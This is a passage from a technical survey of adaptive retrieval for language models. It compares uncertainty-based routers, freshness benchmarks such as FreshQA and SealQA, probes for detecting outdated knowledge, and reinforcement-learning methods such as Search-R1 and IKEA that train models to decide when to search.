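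Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one processor to run IRCoT, 18 each for FLARE and DRAGIN, and less than one for all 27 uncertainty estimates together. For the estimates that compare sampled answers, the counts of model calls equal one plus the number of searches, so they seem to leave out the extra samples and understate the computation. This doesn't affect mean entropy, which needs no extra samples.

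The accuracy gains are less certain. The best estimate beat always retrieving by only eight questions on Natural Questions and three on SQuAD, and most scores have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The researchers also tried five kinds of classifier for each estimate and reported the one with the best final results. With 27 estimates and five classifiers, at least one combination was likely to come out slightly ahead by chance.

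The savings in searches are more convincing. On Natural Questions, comparing sampled answers to decide when to search gave 51.2% accuracy with searches for 58% of questions. Searching for a random 58% would have given about 47.5% accuracy. Using the page-view features that Marina and colleagues tested skipped far fewer searches on the same questions and was slightly less accurate. Uncertainty was therefore the better way to choose which searches to skip, though it required drafting an answer first.

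These savings may not carry over to new kinds of questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the systems tended to search more, sometimes several times as often. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a survey that similarly concluded that entropy-based methods work across many tasks but need a carefully set threshold for each domain. A company would have to keep checking the threshold as its users' questions change.

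### The gap to a perfect router

The "perfect choice" rows come from looking at the reference answers. On all six datasets, the share of questions for which this ideal router searched equals the share that the model got wrong from memory. It therefore keeps every right answer from memory and searches for the rest. Its accuracy is the share of questions that the model could answer in at least one of the two ways, which makes it possible to work out how the 500 Natural Questions divide:

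| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 167 | 56 |
| Wrong from memory | 81 | 196 |

The ideal router answers all 304 questions in the first three groups correctly, or 60.8% of the total. Always retrieving got 248 right, because it led to wrong answers on 56 questions that the model gets right without retrieval. The best estimate got 256 right, closing a seventh of the gap between always retrieving and the ideal router. On TriviaQA, it closed about a quarter of the gap between the better fixed policy and the ideal, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, less than a tenth. On MuSiQue, it did slightly worse than never retrieving.

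Even this ideal router searched for 277 of the Natural Questions, and 196 of those searches did not produce a right answer. A router that could also predict whether a search would succeed would reach the same accuracy with 81 searches. Uncertainty estimates help with p(memory) but provide very little information about p(search).

Some of the gap probably can't be closed. The ideal router picks the better of two attempts after seeing the answer key, so it gets credit for lucky guesses that no real system could identify in advance. It can search only once, so a system that searches repeatedly could outperform it. The perfect classifier that Jeong and colleagues used as a benchmark for Adaptive-RAG could also choose repeated searches, so the two ideals are not interchangeable.

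Better documents change what a router is for. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested 1,659 factual questions that users had put to a product of the company MTS AI, with text retrieved from the web. Each answer had a usefulness score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Method | Average usefulness | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.442 | 0% |
| Mean entropy | 0.601 | 42% |
| Entropy weighted by each token's relevance | 0.728 | 91% |
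| Always retrieve | 0.736 | 100% |
| Perfect choice | 0.743 | 48% |

Searching almost never did harm here, so even a perfect router could barely improve on the results of always searching. A perfect router could have saved half the searches, but no estimate came close. Mean entropy did somewhat better than searching on a random 42% of questions (which would have scored about 0.565), but it still lost a lot of usefulness. The weighted version lost little because it skipped only 9% of searches. For a product like this one, always searching is a sensible default unless searches are expensive.

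### Changed answers and stronger models

The six main datasets have fixed answers, and the copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2018. The comparison therefore measures whether a router can detect that a model never learned a fact or cannot recall it, but not whether the router can detect that a fact has changed. The scoring can count outdated answers as correct, as with the casinos in Atlantic City, so the ideal router would sometimes search the old Wikipedia to replace a newer answer with an outdated one. The MTS AI questions used web pages, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not report separate results for questions whose answers had changed.

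A model can give an outdated answer with no measured uncertainty. If it names the same former prime minister in all five attempts, the average similarity is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, so the system answers from memory. Experiments on changed facts have confirmed that uncertainty is a poor detector of stale answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that even after a search, standard methods may not show higher uncertainty when the retrieved evidence contradicts the model's answer.

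Another limit is that the main comparison used one small model. A stronger model's draft from memory is more often good enough, so drafting first should save more searches.

There is little direct evidence from newer models. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) tested models from several providers, using only confidence measured from outside the model, and found it useful for deciding when to use retrieval. This supports the basic idea of retrieving when a model is unsure. But the study is narrower by design than the 2025 comparison and does not rerun its 35 methods, so their ranking could still differ for today's leading models.

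*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) tries to avoid drafting an answer first. It trains two small predictors on the model's internal activity as the model processes the question. One estimates how often the fact appeared in the training text, and the other estimates whether the model's knowledge is ambiguous or contradictory. If the first predictor indicates that the fact was rare, the system can retrieve before the model starts writing. This would answer the objection by Shen and colleagues, and it avoids the problem that a router cannot count mentions of an answer it does not yet have. But like page views, an estimate of past mentions would not prompt a search when a long-serving prime minister has just left office.

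## FreshQA and the drift probe: recognising that an answer has changed

Popularity and uncertainty help to predict whether a model learned a fact, but even a fact it learned well may have changed since. How likely that is depends heavily on the question. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built a test set called FreshQA that sorts questions by how fast their answers change. It has 500 test questions, divided equally among four categories:

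| Category | When the answer changes | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh corgis |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? | Dorfromantik |
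| False premise | Not applicable | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play |

Questions can move between categories. In 2023, the question of how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if he remarried. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date to recheck its answer.

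FreshQA uses two grading methods. Relaxed grading requires only that the main answer be right, while Strict grading also requires every other claim to be true and up to date. Suppose a model replies that the United Nations had 193 members as of its cutoff in September 2021. The number was still right in 2023, so the reply passes under Relaxed grading, but it fails under Strict because a reader can't tell whether it is current. The same disclaimer wouldn't fail a reply about the first footballer to score a hundred international goals, because that answer can't change. The rule is harsh on a model without search, since it penalises the disclaimer only when the answer could have changed, which is when the disclaimer is useful.

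These are some of the Strict scores from 26 April 2023, as percentages:

| System | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 from memory | 4.0 | 15.2 | 58.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4 from memory | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| Google's answer box or top result | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

Answering from memory, both models scored more than 50 points lower on fast-changing questions than on never-changing ones. Larger models did not reliably do better on the fast-changing ones. GPT-4 unexpectedly scored lower on slow-changing questions (4%) than on fast-changing ones (12%), probably because of the rule about disclaimers. It often opened its answers by mentioning its knowledge cutoff, and its overall score was 46.4% under Relaxed grading but 28.6% under Strict.

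GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. Those refusals would have been a usable cue to search.

### FreshPrompt: search results in date order

FreshPrompt is the method that Vu and colleagues proposed for using search results. It involves no training and only one call to the model:

1. Send the question to Google word for word, and collect the ordinary results along with extras such as the answer box and related questions.
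2. Write each result in the same format, with its source, date, title and a short extract.
3. Sort the results from oldest to newest, so that the newest come last, just before the question, and keep the last ten.
4. Put five worked examples at the start of the prompt, each showing how to reason from dated results to the most current answer.

FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's score by 47 points on fast-changing questions and by 30 on never-changing ones. The second gain is surprising because the model could have learned those facts, but much of it seems to come from the grading. On questions about events before 2022, FreshPrompt added 30.5 points under Strict grading but only 9.9 under Relaxed, so it mostly removed disclaimers and invented details from answers that were already right.

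Sorting by date contributed little. When the prompt contained only the extracts, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest last, 74.0% with Google's top results last and 72.4% with the results in random order. Date order beat Google's order by four questions out of 500, only two of them fast-changing. The number of results mattered far more, with scores of 61.4% for one result and 77.6% for fifteen. Sorting by date is easy and does no harm, but it can't make up for a search that returns only old pages.

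FreshPrompt searches for every question, whatever its FreshQA category. A router could use the category to decide whether to search, if it predicted the category from the question's wording.

### SealQA and scores in 2026

FreshQA's scores are out of date, since the models tested date from early 2023. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that keeps the division into never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing answers. Its questions are ones for which a search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The Seal-Hard set has 254 questions, and the 111 hardest make up Seal-0. Several models, including GPT-4.1, failed each Seal-0 question on every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

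Fast-changing answers were again the hardest. OpenAI's o3, with search, got 39.2% of the never-changing questions in Seal-Hard right, 36.9% of the slow-changing ones and 17.2% of the fast-changing ones. Two other models also took the test without search:

| Model | Never-changing, memory | Never-changing, search | Slow-changing, memory | Slow-changing, search | Fast-changing, memory | Fast-changing, search |
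|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9 | 15.2 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Search helped both models with fast-changing questions and hurt both with never-changing ones. This suggests deciding whether to search by how fast the answer changes, but the possible gain is small. If GPT-4.1 had answered the never-changing questions from memory and searched for the rest, it would have got 55 of the 254 right, compared with 52 when it always searched. DeepSeek-R1 would have done best by searching only for fast-changing answers, with 58 right, compared with 57 when it never searched. These questions were designed to be unusually hard for search, so the benefit could be larger on ordinary ones. Even so, the rate of change doesn't show whether a search will find the new answer.

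Scores have risen quickly. On Seal-0, o3 got 14.4% and GPT-5 got 43.2%. In July 2026, the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) listed scores between 45.5% and 53.4% for five large models. In November, *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported 65.8% for its own 27-billion-parameter search model and 61.3% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference of five questions. Bathys had the advantage of checking its work and trying again if the check failed. In *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 64.6% and 72.0% on the broader SealQA set, depending on the software that connected it to the web. For comparison, five graduate researchers with Google and up to 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on 50 questions sampled from Seal-Hard.

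The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 31.5% on Seal-0 with a basic search agent and 40.5% with the method introduced in *Seer* (2026). Chen and colleagues also cite a published score of 46.9% for the same model. Seal-0's answers are on the public web, so Chen and colleagues blocked pages that might contain them. The newer scores are totals, so they don't show whether questions with fast-changing answers are still the hardest.

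### Defining drift

FreshQA's categories describe a question regardless of which model answers it, but whether an answer is stale also depends on the model's cutoff. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a sign that an answer is stale.

They treat a fact as an entity and a relation, such as the United States and its head of government, and take its history from the dated records in Wikidata. A fact has drifted for a given model if

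answer at the model's cutoff ≠ answer on 27 April 2026

where the second date is that of their copy of Wikidata. The definition ignores what the model says and whether it ever learned the earlier answer. The main dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question asks who held the position in a particular year between 2010 and 2026.

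Elbadry and colleagues then compare the model's answer with the recorded history, which gives five main categories. The examples come from Llama 2 7B, with a cutoff of September 2022:

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model gives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right answer | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Somebody who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
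| Stale-recall | Yes | Somebody who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Whoever held the position at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that is nowhere in the history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Wolf and Tuchel are both outdated answers, but they became outdated at different times. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so a model with perfect knowledge up to that date would have made the same mistake. Tuchel had already left Paris by then, so the model's answer was outdated even relative to its training data, as with the models that Hossain and colleagues found naming former officeholders by default.

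Pooled across the study's six models, 72% of the wrong answers about drifted facts were confabulations rather than stale answers, although some of those may be real former holders missing from Wikidata. The models were small, the questions were about obscure football clubs and companies, and often the models had no old answer to repeat.

### A linear probe for drift

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Elbadry and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the first meaningful token of the model's answer and trained a linear probe on them. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

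score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score means the probe predicts that the fact has drifted. Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It does not change the language model.

If questions about the same fact appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could score well by memorising the label without detecting anything about the fact. Elbadry and colleagues therefore put all the questions about each fact in the same set, with 80% of facts for training and 20% for testing.

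The year in the question is a more serious problem. A question about 2015 can't have an answer that took effect after a 2022 cutoff, so a probe that detected only the year would look like a good drift detector. To prevent this, the main test uses only questions about years after the model's cutoff year. These are the AUROC scores, alongside those for the semantic entropy of repeated answers:

| Model | Cutoff used | Probe, all years | Probe, years after cutoff | Semantic entropy, years after cutoff |
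|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 | 0.55 |

Removing the earlier years lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.09 on average, so the year had been helping the probe, and it may still be. The paper's appendix appears to depart from the stated definition and count a question as drifted if the person who held the position in the year asked about took over after the cutoff. Under that rule, a question about 2026 is more likely to be drifted than one about 2023, because there has been more time for a change. The three models with the earliest cutoffs have the widest range of later years and the three highest scores,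 which fits this explanation, though the longer period also gave their probes more drifted examples to learn from. A test in which every question asked about the same year would show whether the year is still helping.

Other checks suggest that the year doesn't fully explain the probe's performance. When Elbadry and colleagues removed time-related words from the prompts, the average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881. The probe also gave higher scores to stale-recall answers than to anachronisms in every model, so it was not simply detecting the name of someone who had left.

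### Why confidence does not reveal staleness

Elbadry and colleagues tested eleven other methods on the same questions, including token probabilities, several kinds of entropy, and probes trained to detect errors or uncertainty. These methods' average AUROC for detecting drift ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance, partly because a model can repeat an old name with complete confidence. Of the stale-recall answers, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, so an entropy threshold low enough to catch them would also flag more than half of the correct answers for checking.

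The scores are also near 0.5 because the models were wrong about most of the facts that had not changed. Depending on the model, between 46% and 76% of all answers were wrong answers about unchanged facts that didn't name a suitable former holder. Confidence can hardly separate drifted facts from unchanged ones when the model is guessing at both. This is a smaller problem for a router than it appears, because a search would also help with the guesses about unchanged facts. A system that searched only for drifted facts would leave all of those errors in place, so drift and uncertainty seem more useful together than alone.

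Elbadry and colleagues argue that models represent drift separately from correctness and uncertainty. The three probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, and removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.002. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and removing a couple of them rarely makes much difference. Better evidence for separate signals comes from a test in which they trained a probe in the same way to detect correctness and then used it to look for stale facts.

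They simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers and checks those with the highest scores. This is the share of stale facts that each method found:

| Method of choosing what to check | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
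| Drift probe | 63% |

The correctness probe used the same hidden states and the same kind of training as the drift probe but found less than half as many stale facts. First-token entropy did much better than chance here, so confidence is of some use, but with entropy 29% of answers had to be checked to reach the overall accuracy that the drift probe reached with 20%.

The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Accuracy was 76.5% with the drift probe and 71.7% with random checks. These figures imply that the models could answer about 65% of the questions from memory, but by the paper's counts, every model got less than a quarter of the full dataset right. The shares of stale facts found are probably more reliable.

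A separate comparison included the signals that FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR use to decide when to search. It covered four models and only answers that named a real current or former holder. With a 20% budget, the drift probe found 66% of the stale errors on average, DRAGIN's signal 31%, FLARE's 25% and SeaKR's 22%. SeaKR also uses the model's hidden states, so access to them is not enough without training for the right target. The drift probe's lead over the next best method varied a lot between models, from 84% against 38% on Qwen2.5 to 54% against 46% on Llama 3.1.

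### How frozen weights can signal a later change

A model's weights can't record events after its cutoff, but they can contain reasons to expect them. Tom Wolf could not run for a third term as governor of Pennsylvania, and the election to replace him was due in November 2022, so text from before September 2022 was enough to predict that somebody else would be governor in 2024. A team's losing streak or a company's sale talks could give a similar warning. The probe may therefore be detecting facts that were due to change.

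Elbadry and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea with a baseline that does not use the language model at all. It counts how many times a year the answer changed before the cutoff, ρ, and gives a question about year t the score

s = 1 − e^(−ρ(t − τ))

where τ is the cutoff. For an office that changes hands every four years, the score is 0.31 after eighteen months, by the same arithmetic as in the officeholder example. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, well above every method that measures confidence. The drift probe reached 0.905 on the same questions.

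The probe must therefore be using more than the historical rate of change. But the baseline is crude, because it treats a governor in the last months of a final term just like one who took office yesterday. A good forecaster who stopped reading at the cutoff would also beat it, so the probe may still be forecasting. A fairer test would add to the baseline the current holder's time in office and any scheduled end date, or would compare the probe's accuracy on planned handovers with its accuracy on deaths and sudden resignations. If the probe did equally well on the sudden changes, that would count strongly against the forecasting explanation.

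On facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, which the baseline cannot rank at all, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.777. The probe was also weakest on facts with little dated text about them. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appear close to a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. AUROC was 0.782 in the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 in the quarter with the most. This is what one would expect if the signal comes from what people had written about terms, tenures and departures before the cutoff. However, the six models trained on other data, so Dolma is only a stand-in for the text they saw.

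The probe might only have learned that coaches change more often than company owners. To check, Elbadry and colleagues extended the dataset to 18 relations, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when every relation was in the training data. A probe trained on only the original four relations still scored 0.785 on the other 14. So the signal is fairly general, but it could still be a general sense that a fact is due to change, since that would also carry over from one relation to another.

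Elbadry and colleagues put the most weight on an experiment that gave the same question to pairs of models with different cutoffs. For facts that changed between the two dates, the model with the earlier cutoff should have the higher drift score, and it did in at least 97.5% of cases for every pair. They conclude that the score depends on the particular model, since the question was identical. That is right, but each model also had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. A probe that had learned to estimate how likely a fact was to have changed since the cutoff would also give the earlier model the higher score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the score reflects only this estimate or some deeper knowledge of what the model is missing.

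A more mundane possibility is that some models' training data covered the changes. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, and Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with an official cutoff of September 2021, had information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Elbadry and colleagues allowed for this by dropping facts from the probe's training set if their labels would differ were the stated cutoff wrong by up to twelve months, which lowered AUROC from 0.882 to 0.840. They kept the same test facts, though, so these could still include a few changes covered in the model's training data. This might explain some of the signal for changes just after the cutoff, but it is unlikely to explain the signal for changes two or three years later.

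Forecasting is the most plausible explanation, and a forecast is still useful to a router. Its serious limit is that the weights don't change, so a given question gets the same score the day before a surprise resignation as the day after. A drift probe can identify facts worth checking regularly, but its score would not have risen on the morning of Maduro's capture.

The probe also needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell their models through an online service do not normally provide. It needs examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and a new model has very few of these. The simulated system always received the correct answer when it checked a fact, but a real search often fails. All six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the signal is stronger or weaker in larger models. For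 a developer without access to a model's internals, the historical rate of change is easier to use. It identified 49% of the stale facts, more than any measure of confidence did, but it requires a dated history of each fact and a way to match questions to that history.

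## Training a model to choose: from labelled examples to rewards

With page-view thresholds, uncertainty scores and drift probes, separate software decides when to retrieve documents, and the language model stays unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to make this decision itself and to write search requests as part of its output.

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to choose when to retrieve by adding special tokens, called reflection tokens, to its vocabulary. One kind requests retrieval. When the model writes it, the software fetches passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model continues writing. The model uses the other kinds to grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model wrote, and how useful the answer is. A developer can make the model retrieve more or less often, without further training, by changing how probable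 the retrieval token must be to trigger a search.

Asai and colleagues report that their models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, beat both ChatGPT and a Llama 2 chat model with retrieval at answering questions, reasoning and checking facts. The weak point is the labels, which were based on GPT-4's judgements of when retrieval would help. A smaller model learned to copy those judgements and labelled the training text. GPT-4 can recognise the kind of fact people look up, but it can't tell whether Llama 2 has learned a particular one.

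### Labels from a model's own mistakes

Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, took their labels from the model they were training, Llama 2 7B. Their method, Adapt-LLM, works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question without any documents.
2. If its answer is right, add a training example in which the correct response to the question is that answer.
3. If its answer is wrong, add two examples. In one, the correct response is a marker that requests retrieval. In the other, the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, and the correct response is the answer.
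4. Train the model further on all the examples.

They built one training set from Natural Questions, where 75% of the questions got the retrieval marker, and another from SQuAD, where 87% did. They then tested the models on PopQA, using the top passage from Contriever. These are the exact-match scores:

| Method | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 21.4 | 21.2 |
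| Always retrieve | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Adapt-LLM | 36.8 | 38.2 |

Adapt-LLM was good at recognising which questions it could answer from memory. It got 62% to 63% right when it answered from memory. A model trained to answer only from memory got 10% to 15% right on the questions for which Adapt-LLM requested a document. Adapt-LLM also requested documents more often for obscure subjects, although it was never given their page views.

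The model still retrieved most of the time. The SQuAD version did so for 84% of questions. For the Natural Questions version, the paper gives a rate of 82% on all of PopQA and 87% on a quarter of it. The 87% figure is probably right for both, because combining the accuracy with and without retrieval at that rate gives the reported overall score of 36.8%, while 82% would give 38.2%. Both versions were still more selective than the popularity rule, which retrieved for 99.9% of questions when Labruna and colleagues tuned it for the same model. On the quarter of PopQA used for that comparison, the rule scored 36.8%, the SQuAD version 37.3% and the Natural Questions version 35.3%.

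Choosing when to retrieve explains only about half of the SQuAD version's lead over always retrieving. Adapt-LLM skipped retrieval on 16% of questions and scored 5.2 points higher on them than the model that always retrieved, which accounts for 0.8 points of the overall lead. The other 0.7 points came from questions where both models retrieved, so Adapt-LLM must have been slightly better at using the passages.

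A bigger problem is that about two thirds of its retrievals ended in a wrong answer. The model had trained on passages known to contain the answer. When Labruna and colleagues gave it such passages for new SQuAD questions, it scored 89.4%, compared with 22.5% with passages chosen by Contriever. Training questions were labelled "retrieve" whenever the model couldn't answer them from memory, whether or not the search system could find the answer.

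### Running each question both ways

Kim (2026), in *When Should LLMs Search?*, corrected this by running every question twice, once without search and once with search forced. The label depends on which runs succeed:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | No search: it would only add cost | No search: it would do harm |
| Wrong without search | Search | Unsolved: neither choice worked |

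Paired runs would give very different labels from Adapt-LLM's method. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran 500 Natural Questions with and without retrieval. Adapt-LLM's method would mark 277 of them "retrieve", while paired runs would mark only 81 of those 277 "search" and count the other 196 as unsolved.

What counts as success depends on the question. Kim gives the example of "What is the capital of Georgia?", which a model without search may handle well by asking whether the user means the country or the American state. A search may return pages about only one of them, and the model then answers Tbilisi or Atlanta without asking. Search does help when the question is about the occupation of Lothrop Stoddard, an obscure writer and journalist, because it supplies a fact the model lacks.

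Kim trained two small models on these labels, first by showing them the right choice and then by showing them pairs of better and worse choices. Kim measured success with macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for searching and one for not searching. The score for searching is high only if a model makes most of the searches it should and few that it shouldn't, and the score for not searching works the same way. Because of the averaging, a model can't do well by always giving the more common label. Gemma E2B improved from 0.71 to 0.82 and Qwen3.5-4B from 0.71 to 0.84. Gemma mainly learned to skip needless searches, while Qwen also missed fewer of the necessary ones.

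Those scores cover only questions eligible for a search or no-search label. A deployed system also has to handle the unsolved ones, where searching may still help. Kim traces these failures to several causes, including too small a retrieval budget and poor use of the evidence. A better search engine would move some of them into the "search" cell, so a developer who changes the engine should relabel the questions.

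### Search-R1: rewarding only the right answer

A single label per question can't teach a model how many searches to make or what to type. Reinforcement learning can, because the model gets to try different sequences of searches. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used it to train a model that can search repeatedly in the middle of its reasoning:

1. The model writes out some reasoning.
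2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers. The software pauses it, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the results.
3. The model reasons about the results, then searches again or gives its answer.
4. If it does neither in the required format, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends with an answer or after a fixed number of steps.

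The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training does not reinforce the wording of the retrieved passages, because the model did not write them. The prompt states that the model can search any number of times.

One of the training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how much more or less probable training makes it:

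advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model answers the same question four times: correctly from memory, correctly after one search, correctly after three searches, and incorrectly from memory. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore encourages the run with three searches as much as the correct answer from memory. This reward sets C, the penalty for searching, to zero in the rule for when to search. It discourages a search that leads to a wrong answer, but not a useless search that still ends in a right one.

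A model whose reward depends only on its answers tends to search for everything, since searching helps on average. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *SAAS* and counted its searches. The share of runs with no search fell almost to zero within 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of all searches came after the model had found enough evidence.

In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) followed questions that a model answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two searches. By step 240, the model searched substantially more in all three groups, and noisy search results had turned some of its right answers into wrong ones.

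### IKEA: more reward for fewer searches

A simple response is to include the number of searches in the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) sets out many such rewards, and they don't all encourage restraint. ReZero's reward pays for retrying a search, and Pangu DeepDiver's includes a bonus for extra search calls. The reward of a system called IKEA favours right answers that took fewer searches. With the values its developers chose, the reward R for a run with n searches is

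R = 1 + 0.6 × (1 − n/3) if the answer is right

R = 0.05 if the answer is wrong and n is at least 1

R = 0 if the answer is wrong and n is 0

R = −1 if the run breaks the required format

If two runs both give the right answer, one from memory and the other after two searches, the first earns a reward of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the second earns 1 + 0.6 × (1 − 2/3) = 1.2. A wrong answer from memory earns nothing, but a wrong answer after a search earns 0.05, which slightly encourages the model to look things up when its memory fails.

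These numbers imply a threshold for searching. The expected reward is 1.6 × p(memory) for answering from memory, and for searching once it is

1.4 × p(search) + 0.05 × (1 − p(search))

If p(search) is 0.9, searching once earns an average reward of 1.265, which is more than answering from memory earns whenever p(memory) is below 0.79. The model should therefore search for the officeholder eighteen months after the cutoff, where p(memory) is 0.67, and answer from memory for the treaty date, where it is 0.98. If the reward depended only on correctness, the threshold would be 0.90.

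IKEA was trained on equal numbers of "easy" questions, which the original model had answered correctly from memory at least once in several attempts, and "hard" ones, which it never had. The mix strongly affects how often the model searches. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on easy questions averaged 0.49 searches per question, while one trained only on hard questions averaged 1.44. The "at least once" rule can also count a question as easy even if the model usually gets it wrong. A model with a 10% chance of recalling a fact on each attempt has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight.

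Their tests also used equal numbers of easy and hard questions, from four datasets. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 models:

| Starting model | Method | Exact match | Searches per question | Searches, easy Natural Questions | Searches, hard Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-trained | Search-R1 | 45.9 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 3B, instruction-trained | IKEA | 48.4 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
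| 7B, base | Search-R1 | 47.9 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| 7B, base | IKEA | 51.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B, instruction-trained | Search-R1 | 45.0 | 1.85 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 7B, instruction-trained | IKEA | 50.1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

IKEA was more accurate with fewer searches in all three pairs, but only the instruction-trained 7B model seems to have learned to choose between memory and search. The other two models in the table, and a 3B base model, searched almost exactly once for nearly every question in Natural Questions, whether easy or hard. They had learned to stop after one search, which saves money, but not to decide whether a question needed a search at all.

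*AdaSearch* (2025) objects that counting searches lumps necessary ones together with unnecessary ones, so the average number of searches is a poor measure of whether a model chooses well. The count is also a poor reward, because a model can lower it by packing more into each query or by skipping searches it needs. *AdaSearch* argues for making the decision to search explicit, so that users in fields such as finance can see why the model did or didn't look something up.

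The search-related term in IKEA's reward doesn't explain the model's accuracy either. The 3B model trained without it scored 48.6 instead of 48.4 and made 1.86 searches per question instead of 1.07. The term reduced searching without a meaningful loss of accuracy, so the lead over Search-R1 must have come from something else, such as the balanced training questions or the prompt's instruction that not searching is preferable.

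The small reward for a failed search seems to matter more. Removing only that reward lowered the reported average to 43.2%, but one of the eight scores in that average is 0.21, which looks like a fraction entered among percentages. If it should be 21%, the average would be about 45.8%.

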